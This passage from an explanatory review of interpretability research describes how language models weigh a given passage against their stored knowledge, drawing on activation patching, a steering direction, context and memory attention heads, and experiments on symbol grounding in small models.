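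Minder and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after fine-tuning it on 2,048 examples of the task. They patched only the output of the attention heads at the last token, since that is where information from the passage should reach the prediction. Substituting the outputs in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in both directions. But when the switch was towards the passage, the passage's answer became likely only after layer 24. They infer that the earlier layers carried the choice of source and later layers then retrieved the answer.

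### A direction that switches between passage and memory

Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the hidden state that carried this choice. Let $h_s$ and $h_t$ be the last token's states after layer 16 for two prompts with opposite instructions, and let $u$ be a direction of length 1. They replaced only the part of $h_t$ that lies along $u$:

$$h'_t = h_t + (u \cdot h_s - u \cdot h_t)\,u$$

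They adjusted $u$ until this substitution made the answer to the other prompt as likely as possible, without changing the model's own parameters.

Once they had the direction, they no longer needed a second prompt. They removed the instruction and set the state's position along $u$ to 6 to make the model follow the passage, or to −6 to make it use its parametric knowledge. If the position started at 2, they moved the state 4 units forwards or 8 units back along $u$. The part of the state perpendicular to $u$ stayed the same.

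A pair counted as correct only if the model gave the passage's answer in one condition and its own answer in the other. With written instructions, the fine-tuned model got 95% of pairs right. Setting the position along $u$ instead gave 83%, which is high for a change to one dimension out of 4,096.

The same direction worked in some other versions of the model. With it, the ordinary instruct model, which had not been trained on the task, scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The direction also worked well on the base model when the prompt included ten examples, but without examples the base model got no pairs right. It had relatively little effect on a fine-tuned base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that this model's parameters had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found the direction.

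Repeating the whole procedure on Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B produced similar directions, which also transferred to other versions of the same model. The results support a similar mechanism in all three families, but each family had its own direction, so Llama's could not be used in Gemma.

The procedure searched for a direction that would switch the answer, so finding one does not by itself show that the model normally uses it. Unpatched runs provide better evidence. In those runs, versions of Llama that moved further along $u$ in response to a written instruction did the task better, with a correlation of 0.908. The direction also worked on arithmetic and on questions that required an extra step of reasoning, neither of which the search had used.

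However, the experiment tests how models choose between two available answers. The models followed the context better when they could copy the answer directly. In the arithmetic test, they followed "(5+1)/2 = 7" more easily than "5+1 = 8", which leaves the final division to the model. A sentence that clarifies what kind of justice a speaker means doesn't usually contain an answer to copy, so it may affect the model through a different mechanism.

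### Heads that copy from the context

Some attention heads seem to specialise in copying from a passage. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) calls them retrieval heads. The standard way to find them is to insert a short answer into a long context of irrelevant passages and ask the model to find it, as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes. A head counts as copying a token if it gives that token more attention than any other when the model generates the same token. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the answer's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies six tokens of an eight-token answer scores 0.75 on that test.

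Versions of Llama 2 and Qwen with further training for long texts or for chat had the same retrieval heads as their base models. But the retrieval score is based on attention, and a head could attend to the right token while other heads did the copying, so researchers have to disable a head to establish that it matters.

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin, Cao and colleagues intervened on attention heads when a passage contradicted the model's parametric knowledge. They looked for context heads, which promote the passage's answer, and memory heads, which promote the model's own. To find them, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. Both kinds were in the later layers. Disabling memory heads made the model rely more on the passage, and disabling context heads made it rely more on its parametric knowledge.

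The same head can act as a context head on one type of text and a memory head on another. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compared passages in which only a name had been swapped with coherent passages that supported the false claim throughout. Half of the most influential context heads for the first type acted as memory heads for the second. Disabling them would make the model follow a passage with a swapped name less, but follow a coherent false passage more. Claims about a head's role therefore have to be tested on the type of text they cover.

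### Learning to connect words with a scene

The copying experiments use models that have already learned the words. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from scratch to see how they learn to connect a word with something in a described scene. The training text came from CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with young children, with notes on what people were doing and what was around them.

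Wu and colleagues gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. For example, "book" had one token in the note "takes book from mother" and another in the spoken "what's that? a book". The model could learn the connection between them only from how they occurred together.

To test this, they used prompts such as a note that a child asked for a new book, followed by the child saying "I love this". They measured the surprisal of the spoken word "book", which is the negative logarithm of its probability. They then replaced "book" in the note with another noun, such as "toy", and measured the surprisal again. The grounding gain for a word $v$ is the average difference:

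$$G(v) = \operatorname*{average}_{c,\,u \neq v}\;\log\frac{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c, v_{\text{note}})}{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c, u_{\text{note}})}$$

where $c$ is the rest of the prompt and $u$ is the replacement noun. If "book" has a probability of 0.08 after the matching note and 0.01 after the others, the gain is $\ln 8$, or 2.1. They tested 100 common nouns, each with ten prompts and 99 replacements. The gain is a direct measure of context reliance.

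The gain grew during training in transformers and in Mamba-2, a different type of network that can also retrieve specific earlier information. It stayed small in LSTMs, which compress all earlier text into a running summary. Early in training, the gain was larger for words that often appeared in both forms within the same stretch of text. This relationship later weakened while the gains kept growing, so Wu and colleagues conclude that how often the two forms appear together can't fully explain what the models learned. But the relationship would also weaken if the models had finished learning the common words and were still learning the rare ones.

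They then looked for the heads responsible, using a score that multiplies each attention weight by how strongly it affects the prediction error. Gather heads collect information at the noun in the note, and aggregate heads pass it from there to the position just before the spoken word. A head qualified as either type only if at least 30% of its total score was on the relevant connection. Gather heads were mostly in the third and fourth layers of a 12-layer transformer, and aggregate heads in the seventh and eighth.

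To test whether these heads mattered, Wu and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero and did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen heads. They repeated the experiment with photographs in place of the notes, using dialogues about the pictures. In this version, a head counted as an aggregate head if at least 70% of its score for information from the image came from the part that showed the object, or at least 90% in a stricter test. The table gives results from the last training stage they report.

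| Heads disabled | Average number | Surprisal with all heads | Surprisal without these heads | Surprisal without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather, notes | 5.8 | 4.77 | 4.69 | 4.79 |
| Aggregate, notes | 6.7 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |
| Aggregate, images (90%) | 12.7 | 7.69 | 8.40 | 7.87 |
| Aggregate, images (70%) | 34.2 | 7.69 | 8.96 | 8.11 |

With the notes, disabling the aggregate heads raised surprisal by 0.85, making the correct word about 2.3 times less likely if the logarithms are natural. Disabling the gather heads or random heads had almost no effect. With images, disabling random heads had somewhat more effect, but disabling the aggregate heads still had a larger one. The aggregate heads therefore helped to predict the word. A further check would be to disable them in prompts with the wrong noun or object. If surprisal rose just as much there, the heads would be helping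 with nouns in general rather than connecting a word to the scene.

In the experiment with notes, the model learned to connect one set of symbols with another, which is closer to the relational notion of grounding. The experiment doesn't test perceptual grounding, because someone had already recognised the book and written the word down. Wu and colleagues call this setting a proxy and say it can be seen as a study of symbol binding, or how symbols become connected to each other.

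The image experiment is closer to perceptual grounding. The image encoder had learned from pictures without captions, so the language model had to learn which visual patterns went with which words. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a connection and use it when an image is in the context. It doesn't show that the connection changes how the model handles text when there is no image, which is what Roy and colleagues claim for the Llama models. Wu and colleagues also found heads with a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5 7B, a full-sized vision-language model, but left a systematic causal test at that scale to future work.

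### Unusual inputs and backup routes

A passage that calls London the capital of France is unlike most documents that people give to language models. Real documents may supplement a model's parametric knowledge, disagree with each other or be out of date. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), people read the top ten Google results for a range of queries and labelled how the sources related to each other, for example as complementary information or conflicting opinions. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) counts contradictions within the context and within the model's parametric knowledge as conflicts, as well as contradictions between the two.

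Results from artificial passages may not carry over to real ones. Du and colleagues found that assertive wording, such as "Definitely", made contexts more persuasive for yes/no questions. But *Three Regimes* cites a 2025 study by Hagström and colleagues that found almost no correlation between assertive wording and how much models used real documents.

Contradictory passages are also a poor way to compare concrete with abstract words. A passage can simply say that bananas are blue, but an equally clear and implausible claim about justice is much harder to write. If models followed more of the passages about abstract subjects, it might be because those passages contradicted less of what the models had learned. Deleting the context avoids this problem, but a neutral passage should replace it because irrelevant text also affects models.

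Changes inside the model can also create states that ordinary text might never produce. A patched state, for example, combines parts of two runs. The later layers could then respond in a way that reveals little about how they normally work. Researchers can check whether the values they set fall within the range that ordinary prompts produce. When they disable a head, replacing its output with its average over many prompts is less likely to disrupt the rest of the model than setting it to zero.

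An intervention that has no effect is even harder to interpret, because other components can make up for the change. Suppose two heads copy "blue" from the passage, and either is enough to produce the answer. Disabling one changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant when tested alone. The gather heads in the experiment by Wu and colleagues may have had no effect for this reason, or because the prompts were too simple to need them.

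When Minder and colleagues patched states from the question about France into the question about Italy, "Paris" became likely between layers 17 and 23, but layer 24 then suppressed it. The model answered "Paris" only when they also patched layer 24. If they had patched only the earlier layers and looked at the final output, they would have missed those layers' role in retrieving the answer. They also found that different sets of layers could produce the same switch, so finding one set that works does not mean that the others are uninvolved.

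Combining interventions doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because their effects may not be additive. *Memory vs. Context?* cites evidence from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts* that the effect of disabling several heads together can differ from the sum of their individual effects. Researchers therefore need to test heads both individually and in groups, and to confirm the result on passages they didn't use to select the heads.
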